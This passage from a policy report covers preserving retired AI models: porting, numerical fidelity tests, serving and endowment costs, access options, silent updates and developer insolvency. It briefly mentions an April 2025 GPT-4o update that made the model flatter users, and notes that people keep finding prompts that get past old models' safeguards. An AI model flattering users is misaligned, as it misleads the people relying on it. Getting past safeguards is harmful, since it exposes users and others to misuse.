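Porting means rewriting the inference code for current hardware. If each port takes one engineer-year and costs $400,000, three ports cost $1.2 million, though future programming tools may greatly reduce this. A bad port is hard to recognise because the model may still write fluently while some of its calculations are wrong. The fault may also be in the chip maker's software rather than the new code. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* release notes describe a matrix-multiplication bug that could return incorrect results on several generations of chips under particular conditions. NVIDIA introduced it in an update to CUDA 12.6 and had not fixed it when it released CUDA 13.4. The notes also list an unfixed fault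 in grouped matrix multiplication, an operation common in models that divide their work among specialised parts. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.0 Update 3* fixed another bug that could make results incorrect when two operations ran at the same time.

Emulation means running the old program on software that imitates the old chip. People often play old video games this way, but an accelerator is harder to imitate because its maker doesn't publish exactly how it rounds. Cooper and colleagues describe Hawkeye, a project that worked out the rounding in three generations of NVIDIA chips and reproduced it on ordinary processors, at about a tenth of the speed. Hawkeye imitates only the matrix arithmetic, and a complete emulator would have to cover the rest of the chip. Researchers could measure the chips' behavior now, while the chips are easy to buy, because in 2045 they might have no working chip to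 test an emulator against.

A plain reference implementation is a short program that carries out heron-2's calculations one after another, using no special libraries. It needs a server with enough memory to hold the weights. If the server reads 0.5 TB of memory a second and has to read all 2 TB of weights for each new token, a token takes 4 seconds and a 500-token reply takes 33 minutes. That is too slow for a public service, but a historian with ten questions could get answers within six hours. Anyone porting the model to new hardware can also use the program as a precise specification.

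| Method | Illustrative cost over thirty years | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | $0.9 million to $8.1 million for chips | Parts run out, or nobody can repair them |
| Porting | $1.2 million for three ports | The model runs but behaves differently |
| Emulation | Unknown, and high for a complete chip | Rare operations differ from the original |
| Reference implementation | $100,000 for three engineer-months | It is too slow for most uses |

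For most models, the best choice is to write the reference implementation before retirement and port the code when someone wants to use the model. The developer should keep one set of old machines for the first few years so that engineers can settle doubts about the archive by running the original. If the promise includes regular access, the developer should finish each port before the previous hardware loses support. Engineers can then run both versions side by side, which is a better check than any recording.

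### Why a port changes the outputs

Computers store most numbers in AI models with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the sum. Suppose a chip rounds to three significant digits after every step. Adding 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A large model does billions of additions for each token, and different chips group them differently.

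The order of the additions can change even on one machine. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides its sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The model responded 1,000 times to the same request to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the responses diverged from there.

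When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. That slowdown would be a problem for a busy service, but probably acceptable for recording an archive's test outputs.

This method does not make two types of chip produce the same results. Cooper and colleagues tried to solve that problem by fixing the order of every sum in the model's main matrix calculations and using only arithmetic that follows a published international standard. In seven test calculations, their method gave identical results on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. Results from an earlier method that used NVIDIA's own library differed among the chips in all seven tests, by at most five millionths of the size of the outputs.

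Because the arithmetic follows a public standard, a future chip from another maker could in principle reproduce these results exactly. But Cooper and colleagues fixed the order only in the matrix calculations, so other parts of a model could still produce different results on different chips. An archive also benefits only if the developer runs heron-2 this way when it records the test outputs.

Changing the number format has a larger effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six small models on the same hardware in bfloat16 and in FP16, which is also 16-bit but has more significant digits. Between 49% and 100% of the answers changed, depending on the model and the test. Most of the divergence came from near-ties between the two most likely tokens. In one set of 59 diverging answers, the top two tokens were exactly tied in 30. More precise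 arithmetic doesn't always help. Extending 32-bit calculation from the final step to earlier layers reduced agreement between the two formats from 63% to 44%.

A change of format can alter a model's wording without making its answers worse. On a set of programming tasks, one of the models wrote identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but its programs passed or failed the same tests 97.6% of the time. The same model was less consistent on school mathematics, where changing the format turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19% of the problems. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so these percentages may not apply to one as large as heron-2.

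In mixture-of-experts models, differences can also come from the router, which sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks called experts. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that a small error does not change the choice of experts when they lead the others by a wide margin, but can when the margin is narrow. Each expert does a different calculation, so a tiny rounding error that switches experts can suddenly become a large one. *Variational Routing* (2026) found that slight noise changed the selected experts, especially in certain layers. A port of such a model should therefore use high precision in the router, where it adds little computation, but engineers have to test whether this brings the port closer to the original.

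### Testing a restored model

Engineers need to know whether differences between a restored model and the original come from ordinary rounding or a mistake. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper about running compressed language models on ordinary processors, recommends comparing a model's internal results and token scores with those of a trusted version first, then its generated text, and finally its performance on tasks. This order makes faults easier to find. If the restored heron-2's internal results match the archived ones up to layer 40 and then differ sharply, engineers know to look for the fault near that layer.

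The tolerance should be based on how much the original model's own outputs vary. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking that a provider ran the model it claims, sets its threshold using outputs from trusted hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses 200 prompts from each of its datasets to set the thresholds for telling harmless numerical variation from heavy compression or a swapped model. Heron-2's developer can set its tolerance this way before retiring the model, by running its 1,024 test texts on busy and quiet servers and on every type of chip in use.

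The comparison uses the measure of fidelity introduced earlier, half the sum of |p − q| over all tokens, which stays small when nearly tied tokens swap places and is much larger for real errors. Suppose the original model gives "Queens" a probability of 50.1% and "New York" 49.9%, and the restored model swaps these probabilities. The most likely token has changed, but the measure is only (0.002 + 0.002) / 2 = 0.002. If the restored model instead gives "Paris" a probability of 30%, taken equally from the other two, the measure is 0.3.

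Engineers should feed the recorded text to the restored model one token at a time instead of letting it generate its own text. Otherwise, one harmless change early in a reply would make everything after it impossible to compare with the recording.

Suppose the original's outputs differ from one another by 0.004 on average across these conditions, and the developer sets the limit for a restored model at 0.005. A difference of 0.004 means that two runs with the same source of randomness, matched as closely as possible, would pick different tokens about four times in a thousand, so even the original heron-2 could not have met a contract that required identical text. The limit of 0.005 lets the restored model differ from the original only slightly more than the original differed from itself.

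An average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the restored model has a bug that affects only Thai, and 1% of the test texts are in Thai. The model might score 0.05 on those and 0.004 on the rest, for an overall average of 0.0045, which passes. The developer should set a separate limit for each language, for computer code, for long documents and for any other use it has promised to preserve.

*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of companies that serve AI models, publishes bands for how closely each service matches the model developer's own. It compares the two on 1,024 fixed prompts and calculates a score out of 100 from a different measure of distance between probabilities. It labels a score of at least 99.5 "faithful", from 95 to 99.5 "drifted", and below 95 "quantized or modified". A drafter could use similar bands but would need different cutoffs, because the score depends on a constant that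 the benchmark chose for its own data.

Next, the engineers test behaviour by giving the restored model the same tasks as the original and comparing the results one by one. Suppose the commitment allows the model's score to fall by at most two percentage points. In Du and colleagues' mathematics test, the two formats disagreed on 19% of the tasks. If the original and restored models disagree about as often, 2,000 tasks give a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the restored model could pass clearly only if its score was almost the same as the original's or better. With 200 tasks, the margin would be about six points, too wide to show whether the model had met the commitment.

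Developers testing a model on new hardware should score refusals of dangerous requests separately, since the model can still do mathematics as well as before but refuse fewer of these requests. If users are attached to the model, developers could also ask people who knew the original to compare pairs of replies without being told which version wrote each one. They may notice a change of tone that automatic tests don't measure.

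The people who wrote the port should not be able to loosen the limits after seeing the results. The developer can prevent this by putting the limits in the archive with the test set.

### A tax system from the 1960s

The US tax service has run its Individual Master File, the main record of taxpayers' accounts, since the 1960s. Programmers wrote much of it in assembly language, which is tied closely to one type of processor. It has outlasted many generations of hardware because IBM has kept its newer mainframes able to run programs from the older ones. Heron-2's custodian would want the same kind of compatibility from a maker of accelerators.

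No accelerator maker has promised anything similar. IBM's customers include banks and governments that pay for compatibility every year, while most buyers of AI chips want the fastest new ones. Tax software is also easier to check than an AI model because it adds up whole cents. A new machine's total is either right or wrong, so nobody has to agree on how much difference to allow.

The tax service can't stop collecting taxes, so it has to keep the system running or replace it. Its programmers also change the code whenever the tax law changes, so each generation of staff has a reason to learn how the code works. By contrast, Heron-2's weights will never change after 2028, and if nobody uses the model, the engineers who understand its code may all have left by 2035.

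## Keeping an old model available and safe to use

Storing three copies of heron-2 costs $600 a year, which would rent the accelerators needed to run it for about half a day. Providing access therefore costs far more than preserving the model, though how much more depends on the kind of access. The developer also has to keep the model safe for its users, and that work can gradually change the behaviour those users wanted to keep.

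### Why serving costs more than storing

Storing a model's weights takes only cheap disk space, but to run the model, the developer has to load them into the memory of its accelerators. Chips filled with one model's weights have no room for another's, and the developer pays for them even when nobody is using the model. Loading the model only when a request arrives would be cheaper, but enough chips would have to be free at that moment, and loading 1 TB of weights from storage at 10 GB a second takes 100 seconds.

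The invented model heron-mini is half the size of heron-2. Its weights fill 1 TB, so it fits on eight accelerators with 141 GB of memory each, while heron-2 needs 16. The table uses an illustrative $3 per accelerator-hour, but rental prices vary with the chip and contract length.

| Schedule | Heron-mini, per year | Heron-2, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Running constantly | $210,000 | $420,000 |
| One day a week | $30,000 | $60,000 |
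| One week every six months | $8,000 | $16,000 |

Light traffic also wastes most of what the developer pays for. To produce a token, the chips read the model's weights from memory, and they can use one reading for dozens of conversations at once, which is called batching. If heron-mini produces 30 tokens a second per conversation, one person chatting nonstop gets 108,000 tokens an hour from a machine that costs $24 an hour, or $222 per million tokens. With fifty people chatting at once, the cost falls to $4.44 per million.

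The cost per person therefore depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose 2,000 people each get 20 replies of 500 tokens a day. On average, about eight people are waiting for a reply at any moment, so one machine can serve everyone even at busy times, and each person's share of the chip cost is about $9 a month. With 100 users, the share is $175 a month. Wu's sample of posts about GPT-4o came from 6,270 accounts, so a group a third that size could pay for a model like heron-mini out of ordinary subscriptions. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so GPT-4o could cost much more or much less to run.

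The staff who update the software, watch for misuse and answer complaints can cost as much as the chips. Half an engineer's time, at the $400,000 a year assumed for porting, adds $200,000 a year and raises the cost for each of the 2,000 users to about $17 a month. Running the model one day a week saves less on staff than on chips, because old software needs patching even if it rarely runs. A second site, to protect against outages, would roughly double the chip cost again.

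### Does every extra model cost as much as the last?

Anthropic says that it would ideally keep all its models available, but that the cost "scales roughly linearly with each model we serve". Linear growth is plausible, although it doesn't imply that the total cost is large. If each old model needs its own eight accelerators and half an engineer, ten models cost about ten times as much as one.

Anthropic retired seven models in the first eight months of 2026. A developer that retired seven a year and kept them all available would have 70 retired models after ten years. Running them would cost about $29 million a year, at $410,000 each. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, or $15 billion a year. The $29 million is about 0.2% of that, and would be about 2% if each model needed ten times the hardware and staff.

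The cost is probably higher than this sum, because separate models can't share spare capacity. If requests arrive at random, a service that averages 100 conversations at once varies by about √100, or 10, and needs room for perhaps 130 to handle nearly all its peaks. If the same users are spread over ten models that average 10 conversations each, each model varies by about √10, or 3.2, and needs room for about 19.5. The ten together need room for 195, which is 50% more than the single service. Real demand is burstier than random arrivals, because researchers face the same conference deadlines and users read the same news.

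Chips are also scarce. A machine that serves an old model to 100 loyal users could instead serve a new one to thousands of paying customers. In September 2026, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it closed a $200 subscription plan to new customers. When capacity is that short, a machine's rental price understates what a developer gives up by using it for an old model.

Anima Labs, which opposes retiring models at all, replies that an old model needs less capacity as its users leave. This is true of a model running on a hundred machines, which can be cut to ten. But the model still needs at least one machine, however few users remain, because all its weights must be loaded to answer any question.

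Anima Labs also observes that one Claude model was still in heavy demand when Anthropic retired it, and concludes that the retirement saved nothing. If the users moved to a newer Claude model and asked as many questions as before, Anthropic saved only the difference between the two models' running costs. That difference can be large. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic 宣布 10 月 29 日从模型选项中移除 Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) that Anthropic says Haiku 5.5 costs about 75% less to run on average than Haiku 4.5. The figure seems to describe customers' bills, which may not match Anthropic's own costs.

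Dedicated capacity is a stronger reply. If a customer rents whole machines for an old model and also pays for the staff, the developer loses only the chance to use those chips for something else. Amazon Bedrock sells reserved capacity as Provisioned Throughput, but AWS stops selling it for a model once that model's notice period begins, which is when customers learn that they need it.

Anima Labs has also offered to help set up a foundation that would run retired models for the developers. The foundation could make users queue and could close at weekends, which a commercial service can't easily do, so it would need less spare capacity. But it would need a copy of the secret weights and probably of the inference code, which gives thieves another target and may expose trade secrets. Running the models inside the developer's own data centre could reduce both risks. The foundation would still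 need funding for decades, which is harder to arrange than funding for the first year.

Given these figures, cost is a good reason to offer old models only on a small, slow or expensive service, but a weak reason to end all access when the remaining users would pay what the model costs.

### Ways to offer access

| Form of access | Whom it suits | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
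| Continued subscription access | Attached users, people with established habits | All subscribers | The developer can end it whenever use falls |
| Access on request | Researchers, small software makers | The user, by the token, or the developer | Someone has to judge the requests |
| Scheduled sessions | Researchers repeating a study | The developer or a research funder | No use to anyone who needs the model daily |
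| Dedicated capacity | Large companies | The customer | The smallest order is a whole machine |
| A higher late-life price | Companies that need more time | The remaining users | The price can rise until they leave |
| Research-only access | Vetted researchers | The developer | It shuts out everyone else |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Whoever runs the model | Nobody can undo it |

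Scheduled sessions save money partly because they fill the batches. Heron-mini could produce a week's replies for its 2,000 users in about 26 hours at full capacity, but all of them would have to chat on the same day. That would suit someone rerunning an experiment, but not someone who talks to the model every evening.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but has kept it available to everyone with a paid subscription to the Claude website, and to API users who apply. The company says it intends to grant API access liberally. Its announcement, still online in October 2026, gives neither an end date nor a minimum period, so Anthropic could withdraw Opus 3 at any time without breaking a promise. Anthropic chose the model for its distinctive character and its popularity with users and researchers. Those are sensible reasons for a first experiment, but users of other models can't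 tell from them whether theirs will qualify.

Requiring applications for the API but not for the website makes sense, because website users can send requests only as fast as they can type. A researcher's program might send 100,000 requests at once. At 500 tokens a reply, they would occupy heron-mini's whole machine for more than nine hours while everyone else waited. A limit of ten requests a minute would spread the same experiment over a week and use about 6% of the machine. A developer could therefore give low-volume API access to anyone who signs up, perhaps with a waiting list, and review only the people who need more.

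Anthropic did the opposite with Haiku 4.5. On 29 October 2026, it removed the model from the menu for free and individual paid subscribers but kept it in the API and in the plans for teams and large organisations, IT之家 reports. Those subscribers keep their old conversations and can export copies, but if they continue one, Haiku 5.5 answers. Many users attached to Haiku 4.5 would not accept that as continuity.

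In its November 2026 terms, OpenAI told developers that they "may be able to" arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown "in some cases", and referred them to its sales team. It published no price, minimum or maximum period, or list of eligible models. The option could suit a bank that needs two more years to replace a tested system, but customers can't rely on it until they have signed a contract. Individuals who miss a chatbot are unlikely to rent dedicated hardware.

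Amazon Bedrock has charged more for models near the end of their availability. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before 7 September 2026, a model spends at least three months in its notice period at the ordinary price, then at least three more in "public extended access" at a price the model's developer sets. *Surviving a Model Deprecation on Bedrock*, a Barking Iguana blog post written partly with an AI model, gives the extended-access price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. That is twice Anthropic's launch price.

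Doubling the price can make a large difference to whether an old model pays for itself. Heron-mini's 2,000 users receive 7.3 billion output tokens a year. At $15 per million, they would pay about $110,000, half the cost of the chips. At $30, they would pay $219,000, enough to cover the chips, and their payments for input would go towards staff. This works only if most of them stay after the increase.

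Extended access is the second half of the six months' notice and adds no time to it. AWS lists Claude Opus 4.1 as entering its notice period on 8 July 2026, extended access on 8 October and retirement on 8 January 2027. Bedrock's customers get 156 days more than Anthropic's own, who lost the model on 5 August 2026. However, AWS does not expect to approve requests for higher usage limits during extended access, according to *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, an AWS blog post copied on the site of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college.

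AWS seems to have given some customers much less notice than its own six-month minimum. It lists five older Claude models as entering their notice period in certain regions, including Mumbai and São Paulo, between 10 and 15 October 2026 and retiring there 31 to 43 days later. Extended access began on the first day of notice. AWS had announced the retirement of at least one of the five, Claude 3 Haiku, in other regions in March, so attentive customers could have anticipated it.

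Extended access also appears to be ending. AWS does not mention it for models launched since 7 September 2026. After any model is retired, a customer can keep using it only through a private arrangement with its developer.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights gives users the only form of access that a developer can't later withdraw. Someone still has to run the model, and commercial hosts retire open-weight models much as they retire others. AWS has scheduled 26 of them, including Mixtral 8x7B, for removal from many Bedrock regions on 30 March 2027. But Mixtral's users can switch to another host or run the model themselves on a single rented accelerator, which users of a retired closed model couldn't do.

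Once the weights are published, the developer can't take back or correct a model that turns out to be dangerous. Attackers can also use the weights to search for prompts that might work on the developer's newer models. For anyone who thinks models may have interests, another problem is that nobody controls how strangers treat a published model.

The harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. If several open-weight models are already better than heron-mini at every dangerous task it can do, publishing heron-mini gives a criminal very little. The developer can check this by training the safeguards out of its own copy, as a criminal would, and comparing the result with the best open models on dangerous tasks. An old model becomes more likely each year to pass this test, because newer open models keep improving.

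Waiting to publish a model's weights also gives people time to discover abilities that earlier tests missed. Suppose one retired model in fifty is found within five years to have a dangerous ability. A developer that published 50 models on the day they retired should expect to have permanently released one such model. Storing all 50 for five years at $600 each per year costs $150,000, and the developer can then hold back the dangerous one. A promise to publish the weights five years after retirement, unless the model fails a test described in advance, would keep most of the durability of publication and avoid much of the risk. Until then, users would need one of the other forms of access.

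### Upkeep and fidelity

An old model needs upkeep even if everyone wants it to stay the same. People keep finding prompts that get past its safeguards, and the software libraries around it develop security holes that someone has to patch. If the model can open files or browse the web, an attacker who tricks it can do more damage. Anthropic warns that deprecated models are likely to be less reliable than active ones.

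The developer can do much of this work without changing the weights. It can screen heron-2's requests with a filter it built for its newest model, switch off web browsing, or let only vetted researchers use the riskiest functions. These measures still reduce fidelity, because the filter will block some harmless questions that heron-2 used to answer, and a user who relied on web searches will find the old model less useful.

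GPT-4o's history includes three different losses of fidelity. The first was an April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI could reverse because it still had the previous version. That alone is reason for a developer to keep the earlier snapshot, since it may not notice that a new version is worse until after release.

The second, the rerouting of sensitive conversations in September 2025, did not change GPT-4o's weights. Wu recounts that a reasoning model or GPT-5 could reply instead. OpenAI may have been right that a different model was safer for someone in distress. But a person who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional conversations could lose it in those conversations, and a promise to keep its weights fixed would not have prevented this.

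The third loss arose because OpenAI never published a dated snapshot of ChatGPT's later version of GPT-4o. In March 2025 it said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model, but it withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest almost eleven months later without doing so. OpenAI may have kept the weights, but outsiders have no fixed version to run or to cite in a paper. If OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2030, former users could compare it only with their memories and saved chats.

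### How much providers disclose

Users often suspect that a hosted model has changed but usually can't find out whether it has. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much providers tell users about such changes. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and isn't publicly disclosed. A new safety filter can count even if the model's weights stay the same.

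They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. Most questions were worth one point and some up to three, for a maximum of 37. One person scored the companies from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

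The average was 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI had the most points with 23, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20, and Meta had the fewest with 8. Cohere has no chatbot to score, so its maximum was lower and its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's. The totals combine very different things, such as the length of notice and the format of a changelog, so the individual answers are more informative.

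| What the company does | How many do it |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes measured safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each moving label points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot behind a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |
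| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that providers test their models but don't give outsiders a way to match the tests to the model being used. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but programmers use a dated snapshot, and the report does not link those names to it. Only Anthropic names an exact snapshot, and even some of its figures are the highest scores among several internal versions.

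All nine companies failed this test, and none could easily have passed it, because even the full snapshot name returned by an API is the provider's own claim. The study also scored seven hosts, which run other companies' models. One of them, Replicate, identifies each model by a hash, a kind of checksum of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as evidence that a firm link is possible. The hash makes an accidental substitution much easier to notice, but the user still has to trust Replicate to report the hash of the model it is actually running.

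An outsider could instead send the model a fixed set of texts and compare its token probabilities with archived ones, but the contract may forbid this. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly, as Cohere does, or through broad bans on competing use that might cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. A company could grant the same permission in its continuity commitment without waiting for a law.

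The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. By default, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the number format in which it runs each model, so customers of the others may be using a compressed version without knowing it.

The study measured disclosure, so it can't show how often silent updates happen. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a low score isn't evidence of deception. A second scorer might also have judged some answers differently. Some of the drift they describe was public. DeepSeek used the label deepseek-chat for ten releases in nineteen months and listed all of them in its release notes, though probably few of its users read those notes.

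### Which changes to allow

Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for current models. A large change in what a model can do, or in what it refuses, would require a full new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation, and any change to a component such as a filter or a system prompt would be recorded in a public log. They don't set the numerical limits, and they warn that providers might tune their models to the test prompts and let behavior on other prompts drift.

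Changes to a retired model need a stricter rule because its remaining users chose it for its particular behaviour. The developer can sort each proposed change by how it would affect the model's replies.

| Effect of the change | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Replies stay within the archived limits | A security patch or a move to new chips | Allow it after running the test set |
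| Some replies are blocked or come from another model | A new filter or routing rule | Allow it, log the date and reason publicly, and label every affected reply |
| The model's usual replies change | Further training or a new system prompt | Offer it as a separate version with its own name, and keep the original |

Before retiring heron-2, its developer set the first limit at an average difference of 0.005 between token probabilities. The second row needs a limit too, because a filter that blocks enough ordinary questions changes the model's usual behaviour. One reasonable limit is to block no more than 1% of a fixed set of harmless requests. At that rate, someone who sends 20 messages a day would have one mistakenly blocked about every five days. If the filter blocks more than 1%, the developer should offer the filtered model as a separate version.

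The developer has to measure both limits against the original model, not last month's version. Ten filters that each block a different 0.5% of harmless requests would all pass individually, but together they would block 5%, or about one message a day for the same user.

In an emergency, the developer should act before publishing a notice or classifying the change. If someone discovers that heron-2 can help make a biological weapon, the developer should block those requests or shut the model down within the hour, publish a notice within a few days, and then decide which row the lasting change belongs in. The notice can leave out details that would help an attacker.

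Under this rule, OpenAI would have released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users under a new name, and users could have stayed with the old version. OpenAI could still have routed sensitive conversations to other models, but it would have had to label each reply from them. If the router redirected more than 1% of harmless requests, OpenAI would also have had to offer a version without the router, unless it judged that version unsafe and published its reasons. Some users would still have objected, because the labeled replies would not have come from the model they chose.

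Keeping two versions of a model available doesn't have to double the cost. Filters and system prompts are outside the weights, so versions that differ only in these can share the same accelerators and even the same batches. A retrained version has different weights and needs its own machine, which costs $210,000 a year for a model like heron-mini. A developer that can't afford two machines could serve the safer version to the public every day and load the original for vetted researchers one day a week, which would cost $30,000 a year.

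A different model should not count as a new version of the old one. According to TecAdmin, Google redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026. This keeps products working for inattentive customers, and *When the Model Retires* found many such customers. But a researcher could publish results under the name of a model that didn't produce them. A developer can help both groups by redirecting only the customers who have agreed to it, returning an error to everyone else, and including the name of the responding model in every reply.

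## Paying for decades of upkeep and outliving the developer

Running heron-mini continuously costs about $210,000 a year for chips alone, or $6.3 million over thirty years at today's prices. The developer that promised to run it may have merged, failed or lost interest long before then. A commitment therefore needs a source of money and someone to spend it, both independent of the developer.

### Revenue, prepayment and endowment

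The simplest method is to pay each year's bill from that year's revenue. This needs no money in advance and works well while the model has plenty of users. If 2,000 subscribers share the cost of heron-mini, each pays about $9 a month. But if a fifth of the remaining subscribers leave every year, about 215 are left after ten years, and each pays $81 a month. The developer can cover the shortfall with revenue from its other products, but then the model depends on a new budget decision every year. If management approves the money 98% of the time, the chance of thirty approvals in a row is 55%.

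A developer can avoid the yearly decision by prepaying a supplier. Cloud companies usually sell commitments of one to three years, so a thirty-year contract would need special terms. It would also be risky, because a supplier that goes bankrupt in year eight may never deliver the remaining 22 years of service or refund the money.

An endowment is a lump sum that a fund invests to pay the bills. Let C be the annual cost in today's dollars, due at the end of each year, and r the real return, which is the return after inflation. For heron-mini, C is $210,000, and the examples assume r is 3%.

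- To pay the bill forever, the fund needs C / r, which is $7 million. The real return on $7 million is $210,000, so the fund never touches its capital.
- To pay it for N years, the fund needs C × (1 − (1 + r)^−N) / r. For thirty years this is about $4.1 million, and the last payment empties the fund.
- To pay it forever when the cost falls by a share d every year, the fund needs C / (r + d). If costs fall 10% a year, this is 210,000 / 0.13, or about $1.6 million.

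Falling costs make a perpetual promise much cheaper because the early years take most of the money. In the last example, the first ten years account for 74% of the endowment, and all the years after year thirty account for less than 2%.

A 10% annual fall in chip costs is plausible, since heron-mini will never get bigger and new chips usually do more work per dollar. Heron-mini may eventually need only one chip instead of the current eight. But the bill can't fall below the rent of the smallest suitable machine, and the fund can't benefit from new chips until someone ports the code to them.

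### When the fund falls short

The next table shows how much heron-mini's fund needs at different real returns.

| Real return | Forever, constant cost | Thirty years, constant cost | Forever, cost falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $21.0 million | $5.4 million | $1.9 million |
| 2% | $10.5 million | $4.7 million | $1.8 million |
| 3% | $7.0 million | $4.1 million | $1.6 million |
| 4% | $5.3 million | $3.6 million | $1.5 million |

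If a developer plans for a 3% return and the fund earns 2%, $7 million lasts 55 years instead of forever, and $4.1 million lasts 25 years instead of 30. A developer that wants to be confident of keeping a 30-year promise could put in $5.4 million, which is enough even at 1%.

Whether the $1.6 million fund is enough depends heavily on the cost forecast and barely on investment returns. The fund runs out after about 12 years if costs fall by 5% a year instead of 10%, and in less than nine years if they don't fall at all.

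An early loss does lasting damage. If the $7 million fund loses 30% in its first year and then earns 3% every year, it runs out about 38 years later. The trustees can keep the fund from running out by spending 3% of its current value each year. After the loss they would have $147,000 a year, enough to run heron-mini about 70% of the time. They could therefore still keep a promise to run it for as many hours as the fund can afford, but not a promise of constant service.

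Ports and staff add substantially to the headline figures. A $400,000 port every eight years adds about $0.8 million to the thirty-year endowment and $1.5 million to the perpetual one. The perpetual fund nearly doubles from $1.6 million because programmers' wages don't fall with the price of chips. Paying $200,000 a year for half an engineer's time adds another $6.7 million to the perpetual endowment. The total is then about $9.8 million, assuming falling chip costs, regular ports and constant wages, and chips account for only a sixth of it.

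Storing a model's files is much cheaper than providing access to it, so developers that can't afford to endow access can still endow preservation. Three copies of heron-2, a model twice as large, cost $600 a year to store, which a $20,000 endowment would cover indefinitely at a 3% return. Adding a week of an engineer's time each year raises the endowment to about $280,000, though one engineer could look after many models.

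### How long companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales in a large financial database. Half the companies died within about ten years of entering the database, whatever their line of business, and older companies were about as likely to die as younger ones.

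With a half-life of exactly ten years, one company in eight would last thirty years. The study's estimates that allow for companies still trading when it ended are slightly more favourable, with a yearly death rate of 5.8% for the whole period and 5.1% for the later decades alone. At those rates, 18% (e^(−0.058 × 30)) or 22% (e^(−0.051 × 30)) of companies would last thirty years.

Most of these deaths would not have destroyed a company's files. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of them, and bankruptcy and liquidation together only 8%. If every successive owner of heron-2 faced the 5.8% rate and the same mix of causes, the chance of at least one acquisition in thirty years would be about 54%, and of a bankruptcy or liquidation about 13%. The 13% figure may be too low, because some of the 15% of companies that left the stock market and the 28% that disappeared for "other" reasons were probably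 failing.

AI developers may not follow this pattern. The study leaves out companies that never reached the stock market, which may fail more often. It also ends in 2009, before any company was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on training and running AI models. A large AI developer might be more likely to fail than other companies because it has to keep raising or earning such sums, or less likely because a government or a richer company would rescue it. The study also found fewer deaths in the first few years than a constant rate would predict, which fits the theory that a new company's starting capital protects it for a while. A developer's survival so far may therefore be weak evidence that it will survive once investors want their money back.

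### Insolvency

When a US company goes into liquidation, a trustee sells its property to pay creditors. Heron-2's weights would be part of that property. A buyer could usually take them without being bound by the developer's old promises, and if nobody wanted them, the trustee would have little reason to keep paying $50 a month for storage.

If a developer went bankrupt, former users would have little power to enforce its promise to maintain an AI system. A promise on a website may not be a contract, especially with people who paid nothing for it. Even if it is, the bankruptcy trustee can often reject it, leaving users with a claim for money that ranks with those of other unsecured creditors.

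A copy of the system or an endowment is much safer if the developer has already transferred it to someone else. The developer has to do this early, because if it was already insolvent when it gave the assets away, a bankruptcy trustee may be able to take them back. The trustee can generally reach back two years under federal law and often four under state law.

Embodied, which made an AI-powered children's robot called Moxie, had no such arrangement when it ran out of money in December 2024. Its *Closing FAQs* explained that the main investor in a critical funding round had withdrawn at the last minute. The company expected every Moxie to stop working within days because the robots relied on its servers. It offered no refunds and had no staff left to answer questions. Families had paid several hundred dollars, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), and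 now had to explain to their children why a companion was in effect dying.

Embodied's terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice. They also provided for users' data to go to any company that bought Embodied or its services, but did not specify who would run the robot.

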